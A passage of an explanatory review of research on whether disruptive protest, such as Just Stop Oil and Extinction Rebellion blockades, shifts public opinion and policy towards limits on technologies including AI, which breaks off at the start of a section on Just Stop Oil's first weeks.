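# Does disruptive protest build political support for limits on powerful technologies?

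## What is disruptive protest, and how could it produce limits on a technology?

Disruptive protest is protest, legal or illegal, that interferes with ordinary activity, for instance by blocking a road, a doorway or an event. Campaigners have used it against nuclear power stations, genetically modified crops and oil fields, and more recently against companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). They usually want a technology limit, meaning a rule that stops or restricts a technology. Such limits include bans, moratoriums (temporary bans), conditions in operating licences and refusals to let a company build on a particular site. For example, Just Stop Oil, a small British group that disrupted traffic, museums and sports events between 2022 and 2025, demanded that the government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects.

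Activists and scholars have long disagreed about whether disruption brings such rules closer. Its defenders argue that governments and companies ignore any protest they can ignore without consequence. Its critics expect the people it inconveniences to turn against the protesters, and then against their demands. Much of the best recent evidence comes from climate protest, and it may not fully apply to newer technologies. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) point out in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* that public awareness of climate change in Britain was already very high. Just Stop Oil therefore had few people left to inform. Fewer people are likely to hold settled views about a technology they have only just heard of, so a protest could shift opinion more in either direction.

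### From blockade to violence

People who argue about "radical" tactics often group together actions that differ in whether they break the law, damage things or hurt people. A protest can be disruptive without doing any of these, as a legal strike can.

The political philosopher Rawls, in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, defined civil disobedience as "a public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually one that aims to change a law or policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* gives the example of Rosa Parks, who broke the ordinance she opposed when she kept her seat on a segregated bus in Montgomery, Alabama. Opponents of a technology can rarely do the same, because they can't disobey a law that permits a company to build something. They trespass or block a road instead, much as anti-war protesters sat down in government buildings.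 Onlookers then have to work out how the offence relates to the grievance.

Property destruction is damage to things, as when opponents of London's Ultra Low Emission Zone, which charges drivers of more polluting vehicles, cut down its enforcement cameras. Violence here means physical force likely to injure people, as in the 1992 Los Angeles riots, in which 63 people died and more than 2,000 were injured. *When Are Social Protests Effective?* (Shuman, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2023) counts harm to property as violence, while some philosophers treat property damage as a separate category. Readers need to check which definition a study uses, because the "violent protest" in an experiment may have involved nothing worse than a broken window. A legal protest may also do more harm than an illegal one. The philosopher Joseph Raz, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observed that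 a lawful strike by ambulance workers may hurt more people than minor vandalism.

A campaign escalates when it moves to tactics that are more disruptive, more burdensome to others or riskier for the protesters. The Israeli protests against a proposed judicial reform began as peaceful demonstrations. Later, reserve soldiers refused to report for duty, crowds blocked roads on nationwide days of disruption, and workers went on strike. This was a steep escalation that required no violence. Hunger strikes may not interfere with anyone else's day, but they endanger the strikers, so a campaign that turns from petitions to fasting has also escalated.

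### What political will consists of

Political will is the readiness of people in power to adopt and enforce a limit despite its drawbacks. Commentators often use the phrase loosely to explain, after the fact, why nothing happened. *Defining Political Will* (Post, Raile and Raile, 2010) tries to define it in a way that observers can check. Under its definition, political will exists when a sufficient set of decision makers share an understanding of a problem on the formal agenda and commit to supporting a solution they all consider potentially effective.

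Each part of that definition requires different evidence. For a moratorium on some class of AI system, a researcher would list the officials who could pass or block the rule, then check whether they describe the danger in similar terms. Money for inspectors, penalties for violations and support from the agency that must carry out the rule are much stronger evidence of commitment than speeches. A protest could therefore put a problem on the agenda without producing most of what political will requires.

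A fair objection to the whole concept comes from the British government paper *Understanding change as politics, not political will*, which recommends treating inaction as a collective action problem. In such a problem, each party would gain from a joint step but has reasons not to take it alone. Limits on technology seem especially prone to this problem. Several governments might each favour a rule but hold back for fear that foreign competitors would ignore it, and pressure on any one of them would then not be enough.

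### Five routes from protest to a limit

For a disruptive protest such as a road blockade to lead to a new regulation, it has to change what people think or what officials and companies do. The most familiar route is persuasion, in which protesters convince the public that a measure is right and elected officials follow their voters. According to *The Persuasive Power of Protest* (2019), protest wins public support by increasing identification, the sense that the protesters are people like oneself. If persuasion is at work, policy support (agreement with the specific measure) should rise among people who encountered the protest compared with similar people who did not, and officials should then shift as well. Warmer feelings towards the protesters or growing unease about the technology would not be enough to show persuasion unless support for the measure also grew.

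A protest can also matter without changing anyone's position, by raising an issue's salience, which is how important people think it is compared with other issues. Salience matters because politicians can attend to only a few problems at a time. Pollsters measure it by asking people to choose the country's top issues from a list. In the survey that Berglund and colleagues commissioned, respondents picked three out of fourteen. A rise in the issue's ranking would be a sign of success, as would more parliamentary questions and news stories about the proposed rule. Stories about arrests would be much weaker evidence. Media scholars use the term "protest paradigm" for the tendency of news coverage to report disorder and crime rather than the protesters' demands. Attention can also hurt a campaign for an unpopular limit, because it may only alert the majority that opposes it.

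Imposing costs puts pressure on the target directly and does not depend on the public's approval. Activists who occupy land on a pipeline route delay construction, and a boycott takes away revenue. They hope to make resisting the demand more expensive than granting it. Martin Luther King, after the Montgomery bus boycott, thought that appeals to conscience needed "some form of constructive coercive power" behind them. According to Shuman and colleagues, the pressure is more likely to produce a concession when people believe that the protesters would stop once they got what they asked for. If this route works, a measurable loss, such as a delay, a cancelled contract or a larger policing bill, should be followed by a concession, and bigger losses should lead to bigger concessions. Polls could stay flat or even turn hostile. Disruption that burdens only people who have no say over the technology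 would count against this route.

Some campaigners hope instead to make their moderate allies look reasonable. A radical flank is the part of a movement whose tactics or aims are more extreme than those of its moderate groups. The radical flank effect is the change, positive or negative, that the flank causes in support for those groups. If this route works, people who learn about the radicals should think better of a named moderate organisation, or officials should become more willing to meet it. The moderates must also be asking for a limit, because making an organisation more popular would not bring a ban closer if it wants only voluntary standards.

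The last route is recruitment, which shows up as new members, donations and higher attendance at the next event, especially from people who had not taken part before. Shuman and colleagues describe research that used an algorithm to detect violence in photographs tweeted from protests in Hong Kong, Pakistan, South Korea, Spain and Venezuela. Where protesters had been violent, fewer people came to later protests. Newcomers can join lawful, peaceful events more easily because they run little risk of arrest and don't have to explain to friends why they have joined a group of extremists. Recruitment changes rules only indirectly, by supplying people for the other routes, so the benefit may take years to appear.

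These routes can work against each other. Tactics that win attention also tend to reduce public support for the protesters, a finding researchers call the activist's dilemma. A campaign that blocks a motorway may make its issue more salient while becoming less persuasive. Which effect matters more depends on how close officials already are to acting.

### What onlookers read in a protest

In an influential account, *Social Movements, 1768-2004*, Tilly (2004) defines a social movement as a combination of a sustained campaign of claims on authorities, a repertoire of actions such as marches and petitions, and public displays of worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment that make the movement look strong. Sober clothes and the presence of clergy or of mothers with children signal worthiness, while matching badges and singing signal unity. Full streets and long petitions signal numbers, and turning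 out in bad weather or standing firm against repression signals commitment.

Tilly also divided a movement's claims into three kinds. A program claim is about what the authorities should do, such as refuse a licence. In an identity claim, the movement asserts that "we" are a force to be reckoned with, and the displays support this. A standing claim is about the group's place among other political actors, for example as a properly constituted citizens' group. An official can accept that a group is formidable and still reject its program.

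Escalation changes this mixture. Ten people who lock themselves to a factory gate show great commitment and probably unity, but they cannot show numbers, and opponents can attack their worthiness. Berglund and colleagues describe Just Stop Oil in similar terms.

Wouters and Walgrave (2017), in *Demonstrating Power*, tested the four qualities on the people protesters most want to reach. In the spring of 2015 they showed 269 Belgian politicians fictional television reports, each about a minute long, of a demonstration for a fairer asylum procedure. The demand was always the same, but the reports varied in whether the crowd numbered about 500 or more than 5,000, whether the demonstrators shared one message or had several, whether they behaved calmly or broke shop windows and scuffled, and whether they had planned another march. Each politician watched two reports and rated, from 0 to 10, how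 much the issue interested them, how much they agreed with the demonstrators and how likely they were to act.

Larger numbers and greater unity raised agreement, interest and intended action by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points. Calm behaviour raised agreement by about 0.4 but had no detectable effect on the other two ratings, and commitment had at most a slight effect on interest. Average agreement was 6.4 with all four qualities high and 5.3 with all four low. Prior convictions mattered far more, with predicted agreement ranging from 2.39 for the least sympathetic kind of politician to 8.59 for the most sympathetic. Wouters and Walgrave expect protest to have more influence on newer issues than on one as entrenched as asylum, which is mildly encouraging for campaigners against a new technology. But the disorderly version involved mild violence rather than a peaceful blockade, so the experiment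 does not settle how officials judge obstruction. Intentions stated after a one-minute clip are also weak evidence of how politicians would vote.

### Why "did it work?" has several answers

Critics who call a protest counterproductive may mean that it made people dislike the protesters, that it turned them against the demand, or that it gave the government an excuse for harsher policing. Berglund and colleagues sort these complaints by whether they concern public opinion or public policy, and whether they concern the demand or the movement.

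| | The demand | The movement |
|---|---|---|
| **Public opinion** | Did the protest turn the public against what the protesters want? | Did it turn the public against the wider movement? |
| **Public policy** | Did it harm policy related to the demand? | Did it increase repression of protest? |

The answers can differ from cell to cell. Most of the British public disliked Just Stop Oil, for instance, while concern about climate change hardly moved. Backfire here means that a protest moves opinion or policy away from what the protesters want, so it belongs in the left-hand column. Dislike of the protesters is a different result, though it may do damage later by making recruitment harder. All four questions in the table are about harm, so a campaign that had no effect could get four reassuring answers. Showing that a protest is effective requires asking the positive version of each question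 and measuring salience, which has no cell in the table.

Shuman and colleagues require any claim of success to specify the type of action, the audience and the outcome. They distinguish peaceful protest within accepted norms, nonviolent protest that breaks those norms (sit-ins, strikes, blocked roads) and violent protest, and treat movements with a radical flank as a further case. Audiences are either sympathetic or resistant to the change, and the outcome is either mobilisation (joining or backing the protest) or policy change. Earlier studies seemed less contradictory when sorted this way. Peaceful, conventional protest did best at mobilising sympathisers, while more disruptive protest could increase support for policy change among people who resisted it. Their explanation is that resistant people mainly want the disruption to end, and a concession is one way to end it.

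This effect seems to have a limit. In a study of the American civil rights movement, sit-ins worked in places with medium to high resistance, but did least to change policy in counties where past voting for segregationist policies was extremely high.

The scheme is useful, but it is hard to apply to technology limits for two reasons. First, its "policy change" category includes both a member of the public telling a researcher that they favour a policy and a government enacting one, although public support doesn't necessarily lead to enactment. Second, the studies mostly concern audiences within the general public in Western democracies, while the decisive audience for a technology limit may be a regulator or a company's board.

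### Why cause is hard to establish

Suppose that protests against a technology grow, and a year later more people support a ban. The protests may have persuaded them, but concern may already have been rising and brought people onto the streets, or an accident may have both alarmed the public and filled the marches. We can't distinguish these explanations just by comparing opinion before and after the protests. Effects on policy are even harder to establish, because a government decides once, for many reasons, and nobody can observe what it would have decided without the protest. Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it had achieved its demand, but Berglund and colleagues judge it impossible to say whether any party would have taken a different position without the group.

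Survey experiments address part of this problem. Researchers show randomly chosen people different texts or images and compare their answers, so prior concern cannot explain the difference between groups. But participants read or watch what the researcher chose, usually once and with no reply from the other side. Outside the experiment, people hear about a protest through newspapers they already trust, sit in the traffic it caused, or never notice it. Opponents respond, and the effect may fade within weeks or build up over repeated actions. An experiment can therefore show that a particular description of a protest changes opinion, but not how many people will encounter that description.

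Literature reviews reflect these difficulties. *A systematic review of the outcomes of sustained environmental collective action* covered 113 studies and counted 59 distinct outcomes among them. The studies did not consistently back their causal claims with evidence. *The Impacts of Climate Activism* (Thomas-Walters, Scheuch and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 studies and found strong evidence that activism shifts public opinion and media coverage in a pro-climate direction, though the effect varied with context and tactics. It found only moderate evidence that activism pressures policymakers to talk more about climate change. According to the Commons Library's summary, most of the 50 studies measured intermediate outcomes like these rather than direct effects on policy or emissions.

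## Do people who see a disruptive protest turn against its cause?

In survey experiments, people who read about a disruptive protest almost always think less of the protesters than people who read about a peaceful one. Support for the protesters' demand varies much more, falling in some experiments, staying the same in several, and rising slightly in one broad trial. For a campaign to limit a technology, support for the demand matters more than the protesters' reputation, because a government can adopt a rule even if voters dislike the people who called for it.

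Defenders of disruption often accept that it makes activists unpopular. Waging Nonviolence's *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it* (2022) argues that the public may ridicule and even hate groups such as Just Stop Oil without turning against the climate movement as a whole. The best-known experiments on the question suggest that disruptive protest does turn people against the movement behind it.

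### The activist's dilemma

In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) report six experiments on how Americans respond to "extreme protest", which they define as actions that observers see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. Examples include blocking a highway and vandalising property. The movements included animal rights campaigners, opponents of abortion and opponents of Donald Trump. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to the psychology site Psyciencia.

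In all six experiments, participants supported a movement less when its actions were more extreme. In five of the six, they also became less supportive of the movement's central cause. Neither result depended much on participants' ideology or their earlier opinion of the issue.

Feinberg and colleagues explain the loss of support as a chain of reactions. Observers judge the action immoral and so feel less emotionally connected to the movement. This makes them identify with it less, which lowers their support. Weaker identification accompanied the loss of support in every experiment. In the last three, the researchers tested the whole chain with serial mediation analysis, a statistical method for checking whether data fit a sequence in which each step transmits part of an effect to the next.

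The evidence that extreme protest actions reduce support is better than the evidence for why they do. Random assignment shows that the extreme action itself lowered support, but the experimenters could not randomly assign people to find an action immoral or to identify with a movement. The statistics would look much the same if people turned against the protesters first and only afterwards said they had little in common with them.

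Disruptive protests also reduced support among people who shared the protesters' politics. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Willer is a professor, conservative participants became less supportive of the anti-abortion movement after reading that activists had blocked the entrance to a clinic. Liberals reacted similarly to anti-Trump protesters who delayed cars carrying his supporters to a campaign event. A campaign against a technology therefore can't assume that people who already fear the technology will excuse disruptive tactics.

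Many activists seem to expect disruptive protest to win support for their cause. In a pilot survey of 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, and they believed it would increase popular support. *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, an earlier version of the research, contains the same finding. If these activists are typical, some campaigns escalate because they misjudge how the public will react. Activists may still be right that escalation attracts attention and puts pressure on institutions. Feinberg and colleagues relied on earlier research for those benefits, and their six experiments measured only the loss of popular support.

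None of the movements in their abstract was trying to restrict a technology, so applying the result to technology limits takes some guesswork. According to the Stanford account, the researchers think extreme protest is unlikely to change opinions about a cause with a long history of moral debate, such as abortion. Most people have not spent decades arguing about a new technology, so their dislike of the protesters could spread more easily to the demand. On the other hand, Willer suspects that protesters keep their moral standing when observers see them as striking back at a very immoral opponent, such as a repressive dictatorship. A company would have to look very bad for its opponents to benefit in this way. Willer and colleagues also suggest that protesters explain themselves, for instance with signs that tell delayed drivers why the matter is urgent.

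### Obstruction without damage

In these experiments, "extreme" covers a wide range of tactics. Reactions to vandalism are weak evidence of how people would react to a peaceful blockade. Even comparing a march with a sit-in can mislead, because the two usually differ in legality, location, crowd size and whom they inconvenience.

In *Worth the Risk?*, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) gave 1,698 residents of Germany a fictional news report about a climate protest near the transport ministry in Berlin. They did this in June 2023, at the height of the road blockades by the German climate group Last Generation. The report had three versions, which were nearly identical apart from what happened at the protest. In the first, the protesters stood in a park beside the ministry. In the second, they blocked the adjacent street. In the third, they blocked the street and a driver tried to drag one of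 them away.

Participants rated the protesters' actions on a scale from 1 to 11, with higher scores being more favourable. The average was 8.0 for the demonstration in the park, 5.9 for the blockade and 5.6 for the blockade with the angry driver. Support for the protesters' demands, feelings towards climate activists in general and likelihood of voting for any of the main parties did not differ significantly between the three versions.

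Joly and colleagues had expected the driver's aggression to win back some sympathy, as violence against peaceful civil rights marchers did in the United States, but it did not. For ethical reasons they described only mild violence, so a serious assault might have a different effect. Green voters, the activists' most natural allies, rated the actions lower when the driver intervened than when they read about the blockade alone, although their support for the demands did not fall.

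Joly and colleagues recruited through social media and an old mailing list, and their sample was not representative. Participants leaned left, and two-thirds were male. It is reassuring that the pattern was similar among right-leaning voters and regular drivers. A more serious obstacle to generalising is that 23% of those who read about the park later said that the activists had blocked a street. Last Generation was so familiar by then that some readers apparently remembered a blockade the article had not described, and a single article could hardly change such fixed impressions.

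Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, found a similar separation in the United States. They showed 2,856 people an article about a protest against offshore oil drilling. The protest was either a legal march or an act of civil disobedience that ended in arrests. Participants then said whether offshore drilling for oil and gas should expand. The researchers chose this question because Americans split about evenly on it, so opinion could move in either direction.

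Support for the activists was clearly lower after civil disobedience. Opinion on drilling was about the same in both groups, and the data were roughly eight times as likely under the hypothesis of no difference as under the alternative the researchers specified. The evidence still favored no difference, but less strongly, in a further analysis that accounted for party affiliation. In some versions, an environmental scientist endorsed or joined the protest, but this did not increase support for the activists or their position. Recruiting experts may therefore not solve the dilemma.

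This experiment is more useful here than one about general concern for the climate, because refusing to expand offshore drilling limits a technology. But the American parties have fought over drilling for years, and party affiliation predicted every answer better than anything in the article did, so the result may not apply to a technology on which parties have not yet taken sides. *Mona Lisa is not smiling anymore* (Mannoni, 2026) also found disapproval of the protesters but no meaningful change in environmental attitudes, among about 1,000 Italians who read about protests that targeted artworks.

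### Can people worry more and agree less?

Most of these experiments measured what people want done, but a protest might also change how worried they are. Nylund, Thai and Hornsey (2025) tested this in two studies, the first with 178 psychology students in Australia and the second with a politically representative sample of 511 people in Britain (described in Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests*, 2025). Some participants read about a peaceful rally with placards, and others read about activists who blockaded a property and defaced it with spray paint.

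In both studies, reactions to the activists fitted the chain that Feinberg and colleagues proposed. Readers considered the disruptive group more immoral, felt less connected to it, identified with it less and supported it less. In the British study, which had more detailed questions about climate change itself, those who had read about the blockade were, unexpectedly, more concerned about climate change and more inclined to act on it than those who had read about the rally. Nylund and colleagues found no sign that the broader climate cause lost support.

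Nylund suggests that climate change may now be so widely recognised as urgent that people keep supporting action even when they dislike the protesters. If that is right, the finding offers little reassurance to campaigners against a new technology, whose cause lacks such wide agreement. Someone who has never thought of the technology as dangerous may learn about the danger and the offensive protest at the same time.

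A French experiment found a much worse result for disruption. Fuller and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, surveyed a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Everyone outside a control group learned about one of four actions: a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. Compared with the control group, people who learned about the extreme actions were less supportive of the activists, less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of climate policies, such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. The drops were larger for more extreme actions. A more moderate climate group gained no support from the contrast.

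These two results are compatible because concern about the climate differs from support for climate policy. A person can become more worried about the climate but less keen on a carbon tax, particularly if they now associate the tax with protesters who damage property. The studies also made different comparisons. Nylund and colleagues compared a disruptive protest with a moderate one, whereas Fuller and colleagues could compare each protest with their control group.

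The French study is the strongest experimental evidence that disruption can reduce support for the policy as well as for the protest group. It was large, representative and preregistered (the researchers recorded their plan before they collected the data). If its experimental groups were equal in size, each had about 1,600 people, enough to detect even a small drop statistically. The result is therefore stronger evidence that support fell than that the drop was large enough to matter. It also conflicts with the findings of Joly and colleagues and Dablander and colleagues, and no obvious feature of the designs explains all of the disagreement. French voters may have had weaker existing views on a carbon tax than Americans had on drilling, which could explain some of the difference, but nobody has tested this directly.

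### More attention, less agreement

In "The Activist's Trade-off", political scientist Clara Vandeweerdt measured both sides of the dilemma in the same experiment. The paper covers two real protests, a blockade of a Danish motorway and the interruption of a televised snooker match in Britain. According to the University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025), some participants read a news article about a protest before answering questions about politics and the climate, while the others answered the same questions without reading anything.

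People who read about the Danish activists' road blockade were "10 to 19 percent more likely" to name climate change as a major issue for society. That phrase could mean percentage points or a proportional increase, which would be far smaller. Readers' general concern about climate change and their willingness to act on it stayed the same. The activists had blocked the road to oppose the construction of new motorways, but readers became more likely to favour it.

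Vandeweerdt stresses that the gain in attention was considerably larger than the backlash. This is encouraging if a campaign's main problem is that nobody is thinking about its issue. But the two effects concern different outcomes, so one does not cancel out the other. If a government is about to decide on a motorway, extra attention to the climate may make ministers more careful, or it may draw them into a debate in which slightly more voters than before want the road. Of all the experiments so far, this one comes closest to a dispute over whether to permit a site such as a power station or a data centre, and the protesters' specific demand lost support.

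Two protests are a narrow basis for conclusions about disruption in general. In a later study, *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, Vandeweerdt and Kenward tested a much broader sample of what the British public reads. They collected every mainstream news article about a disruptive environmental protest in Britain over the two years to October 2025. They drew 100 of these at random, giving widely read articles a higher chance of selection, and used AI to shorten the long ones. About 26 people read each article. They then compared the 2,573 readers with 649 people who had read no article.

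More of the readers named the environment as one of the top problems facing Britain, an increase of "13%" from a baseline of 13%. Average support for three environmental policies, including ending sales of new petrol and diesel vehicles by 2035, rose by "3%" from 47%. The share who agreed with "I see myself as an environmentalist" fell by "5%" from 54%. Concern about climate change and intentions to act did not measurably change.

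These figures only make sense as percentage points. A proportional rise of 13% would take the first figure from 13% to 14.7%. That 1.7-point difference would be within the margin of error, which is about 2.9 points for groups of this size, but Vandeweerdt and Kenward list the increase among the results outside it. So the share must have roughly doubled, from 13% to about 26%.

By the same calculation, the margin of error for a figure near 50% is a little over 4 points, which casts doubt on the reported 3-point gain in policy support. The researchers presumably used a more sensitive method than comparing two percentages, such as analysing participants' full range of answers, but this gain is still the least secure of the three changes. Vandeweerdt and Kenward call all of these results preliminary, and no final paper seems to have appeared by December 2026.

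Taken at face value, the trial suggests a milder dilemma for activists than the one Feinberg and colleagues described. Disruption won attention and some agreement, but fewer people wanted to call themselves environmentalists. Vandeweerdt and Kenward lean towards seeing the protests as beneficial overall, because they think policy support matters more directly. They also suspect that readers who rejected the label often meant only that they were not like the people in the article. They asked twelve colleagues in the field which outcome was more important. Six leaned towards policy support, one chose environmentalist identity and five thought it too uncertain to call.

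The loss of environmentalist identity may have limited the gain in policy support, since participants whose identity weakened more also showed a smaller gain. This is consistent with the account that disruptive protest reduces support by weakening identification, though other influences outweighed that effect in this trial.

### Why did policy support fall in one study and rise in the other?

The most likely reason is that the two studies asked about different policies. In the Danish case, readers gave their opinion on the activists' own demand, so those annoyed with the activists could express it by favouring motorways. The later trial asked every participant about the same three environmental policies, whatever the protesters in the article wanted. A protest by Just Stop Oil, which featured in much of the coverage, might remind someone that the environment is a serious problem and so make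 them more willing to support a phase-out of petrol cars, without persuading them to support the group's own demand. A campaign to ban one technology could similarly increase support for regulation in general while reducing support for the ban. To test this, researchers would need to ask about both after the same article.

The articles also differed. A sample of 100 reports averages over good and bad publicity, while the results for a single blockade depend on how one newspaper described it. Many of the British articles covered harsh legal measures against protesters, which could have earned them some sympathy. The fall in one study and the rise in the other were also both small enough that chance could explain part of the difference.

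Vandeweerdt and Kenward looked for features of the articles that explained why some had better effects than others. They detected few differences based on what the activists had done or how the journalist had reported it. With about 26 readers per article, they could have detected only fairly large differences.

### Does hostile coverage do the damage?

Perhaps people turn against a protest because of how journalists describe it. The "protest paradigm", a pattern of negative news coverage of protests, gives some reason to think so. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which the news often portrayed even non-disruptive protests this way.

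Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026), in *Do Words Matter?*, tested whether the tone of a report about climate activists affects donations. Their 1,907 British participants earned up to £2 by counting zeros in grids of digits, then read a short news-style report. It described the activists' behaviour as either moderate or radical and portrayed them either neutrally or negatively. Participants could then give any share of their earnings to a climate charity.

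Participants noticed the hostile tone, rating the negative reports 78 out of 100 for negativity and the neutral ones 43. But the tone changed their behaviour very little. They gave away 22.9% of their earnings after a neutral report and 20.2% after a negative one, a gap worth about five pence to someone who had earned the full £2. The gap narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). The difference between moderate and radical activists was even smaller, at 22.1% against 20.9%, and could easily have been due to chance.

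Hostile wording hurt the moderate activists about as much as the radical ones, by 2.6 percentage points compared with 2.7. If that small effect is real, staying peaceful is not enough to avoid it. Bechtoldt and colleagues also asked some participants to write about why the activists had acted and others to write about how. They expected the first group to be more forgiving of radical behaviour, but the two groups' donations did not differ significantly. In the American experiment, Dablander and colleagues also let participants donate possible prize money, and the legal march drew slightly more than civil disobedience.

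Tone and tactics may still matter. Bechtoldt and colleagues could reliably detect an effect of tone only if it was at least about 4 percentage points, so they would probably have missed a lasting loss of one or two points. Giving to a climate charity is also different from supporting a rule. People who distrust a group that wants to restrict a technology might still donate to research on the technology's safety, and that donation wouldn't show whether they support a ban.

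### What forced exposure leaves out

Survey experiments cannot show how many people a protest would reach, and outside the laboratory hardly anyone hears about a quiet march. James Ozden, who studies protest movements, centres his critique in *Feinberg et al., 2020* on this point. He argues that the experimenters remove the radical action's main advantage by showing it to the same number of people as the moderate one. Outside the experiment, far more people see the radical action, even if it has a smaller benefit per viewer. Vandeweerdt's remarks support his premise. According to the University of Copenhagen, she observes that even a large peaceful march struggles to get media coverage.

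The objection is correct but limited, as simple multiplication shows. The total change in opinion is the number of people reached times the average effect on each of them. In the table's example, 100,000 people read about a quiet march and 2 million read about a blockade. All the reach and effect figures are invented for illustration.

| Outcome (invented figures) | March, 100,000 readers | Blockade, 2,000,000 readers |
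|---|---|---|
| Name the issue as a top problem | +5 points: 5,000 more people | +10 points: 200,000 more people |
| Support the demand, if both protests persuade | +4 points: 4,000 more people | +1 point: 20,000 more people |
| Support the demand, if the blockade repels | +4 points: 4,000 more people | −1 point: 20,000 fewer people |

When both protests persuade, the march is four times as effective per reader, but the blockade wins five times as many supporters because it reaches 20 times as many people. With that reach, the blockade wins more supporters whenever its effect per reader is more than a twentieth of the march's, which illustrates Ozden's argument.

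If the blockade repels more readers than it wins over, more coverage means a larger loss of support. The cause would lose 20,000 supporters among the same 2 million readers, and 40,000 if the activists doubled their coverage. A campaign that expects this result would do better to stay out of the news, unless it values the extra attention more than the lost support.

Which case applies therefore depends on whether the effect per reader is above or below zero, and an experiment that only compares a blockade with a march cannot determine that. In the table, the blockade does worse per reader than the march in both cases, by 3 points in one and 5 in the other, so a researcher who saw only that gap might report harm in both. Much of the evidence against disruption has this weakness, including Feinberg and colleagues' main finding that more extreme actions earned less support than milder ones.

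Studies with a control group provide better evidence, but their results conflict. Fuller and colleagues found that extreme protest pushed policy support below the level of their control group, so wider coverage would have reduced support further. The Danish motorway blockade also reduced support for its demand. Vandeweerdt and Kenward found a small positive effect on support for general environmental policies, which wider coverage would have increased. Both of Vandeweerdt's studies found a positive effect on salience, where Ozden's argument is strongest.

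The multiplication also assumes that each person reads about a protest once and that the effect lasts. Mayrhofer and colleagues suspect that repeated exposure partly explains why other studies disagree. They note that experiments with fictional groups have tended to find harm, perhaps because they capture people's initial annoyance. Studies of real groups, which people have had time to get used to, more often find neutral or positive effects. For example, Brehm and Gruhl's *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* (2024) found that concern about climate change in Germany rose after protests, particularly before the public was widely aware of the problem.

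The public's response to protests against a new technology may be a first reaction, because few people will have heard of the group and many will be hearing about the danger for the first time. An experiment with an invented group could therefore predict the response to an early blockade of a laboratory better than a survey about climate activists whom the public has known for years. If the annoyance fades as people become familiar with a group, the campaign would still have to last long enough for that to happen.

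## What happened to public opinion during real disruptive campaigns?

In most of the campaigns researchers have tracked, people disliked the disruption but did not turn against the cause. Concern about the issue held steady or rose slightly, while support for the protesters' specific demands hardly moved. The main exception was in Britain, where support for a proposed ban on new oil and gas licences fell while Just Stop Oil was in the headlines and later recovered.

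Much of this evidence comes from surveys taken before and after a protest. Unlike experiments, they capture how people encounter a protest in everyday life, but they measure the combined effect of everything that happened between the two dates. If a blockade reduced support for a proposed ban by three points while news of an accident raised it by three, the surveys would show no change. Finding no change can rule out a large overall shift, but it can't prove that the protest had no effect. To isolate the protest's effect, researchers add an experiment, compare people interviewed only days apart, or compare places with and without protests.

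### Ten days of blockades in London

In April 2019 Extinction Rebellion, a climate movement that began in 2018, blocked five road junctions in central London for ten days. Police made more than 1,000 arrests. The movement wanted rapid government action guided by a citizens' assembly, a panel of randomly chosen people who hear from experts and decide what should happen.

For *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom* (Kenward and Brick, 2024), a polling company surveyed a nationally representative sample of 832 adults at the start, 540 of them again during the blockades, and 442 in the weeks afterwards. Almost half had dropped out by the end. The researchers compared each person's answers with that person's earlier ones, so the dropouts could not create a false change in opinion, but the results may not apply to people like those who dropped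 out.

The share of people who had heard of Extinction Rebellion rose from 9% to 48% during the blockades and was 50% afterwards. Environmental concern rose by 0.06 standard deviations during the blockades and was 0.16 above its starting point afterwards, both small changes. Average support for the disruption and willingness to take part in activism did not change significantly, but opinions on both became more divided as some people grew more favourable to the activists and others less so. Average support for a citizens' assembly, the movement's most distinctive demand, did not change significantly either. That question asked whether an assembly would do better than British governments had done, so it partly measured opinions of those governments.

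The blockades may not have caused the rise in concern. People who learned of Extinction Rebellion between the first two surveys became no more concerned than people who still hadn't heard of it. Kenward and Brick mention two other possible causes, the 2019 school climate strikes and a widely discussed David Attenborough documentary. They still consider the blockades the most likely explanation, because in separate polls the share of Britons who named the environment among the country's top three issues rose from roughly 17% to 27% at that time, when no prominent school strike took place. This timing doesn't rule out the documentary, however, and the polls measured how many people considered the environment a top issue, not how concerned they were about it.

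The researchers also ran an experiment alongside the survey. On the first two days of the blockades, before most people had seen much coverage, they gave each of 1,441 people either a BBC news clip, a *Daily Mail* article, a video by Extinction Rebellion or, as a control, a clip about Shakespeare's house. The table compares each of the first three groups with the control group.

| Outcome | BBC clip | *Daily Mail* article | Extinction Rebellion video |
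|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental concern | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Dissatisfaction with government action | No effect | No effect | Small rise |
| Support for the disruption | Small rise | No effect | Medium-to-large rise |
| Willingness to take part in activism | No effect | Very small fall | Very small rise |
| Support for a citizens' assembly | No effect | Small fall | No effect |

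These differences help explain why opinions about activism diverged. They don't show that the *Mail*'s editorial line lowered support, because this article was fairly neutral and was the only written source. None of the three sources raised concern, so the experiment doesn't confirm that the rebellion raised concern nationally.

Extinction Rebellion paid for the research through an anonymous donation, and Kenward took part in the blockades. Brick advised as an outsider. They recorded most of their hypotheses after collecting the data but before analysing them, though not the hypotheses about opinions spreading apart. The movement released the anonymous data. Kenward and Brick had predicted that every outcome would rise and openly reported that most did not, which makes it less likely that their sympathies distorted the figures. Their sympathies are more likely to have affected the interpretation,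 including how confidently they credit the rebellion for the rise in concern.

### Just Stop Oil's first weeks

Just Stop Oil started blockading refineries and oil depots on 1 April 2022. Social Change Lab, a non-profit that studies protest movements, had YouGov survey about 2,000 people on 29 March and new samples on 9 and 19 April. Extinction Rebellion was also protesting that month, so the surveys cannot separate the two groups' effects.

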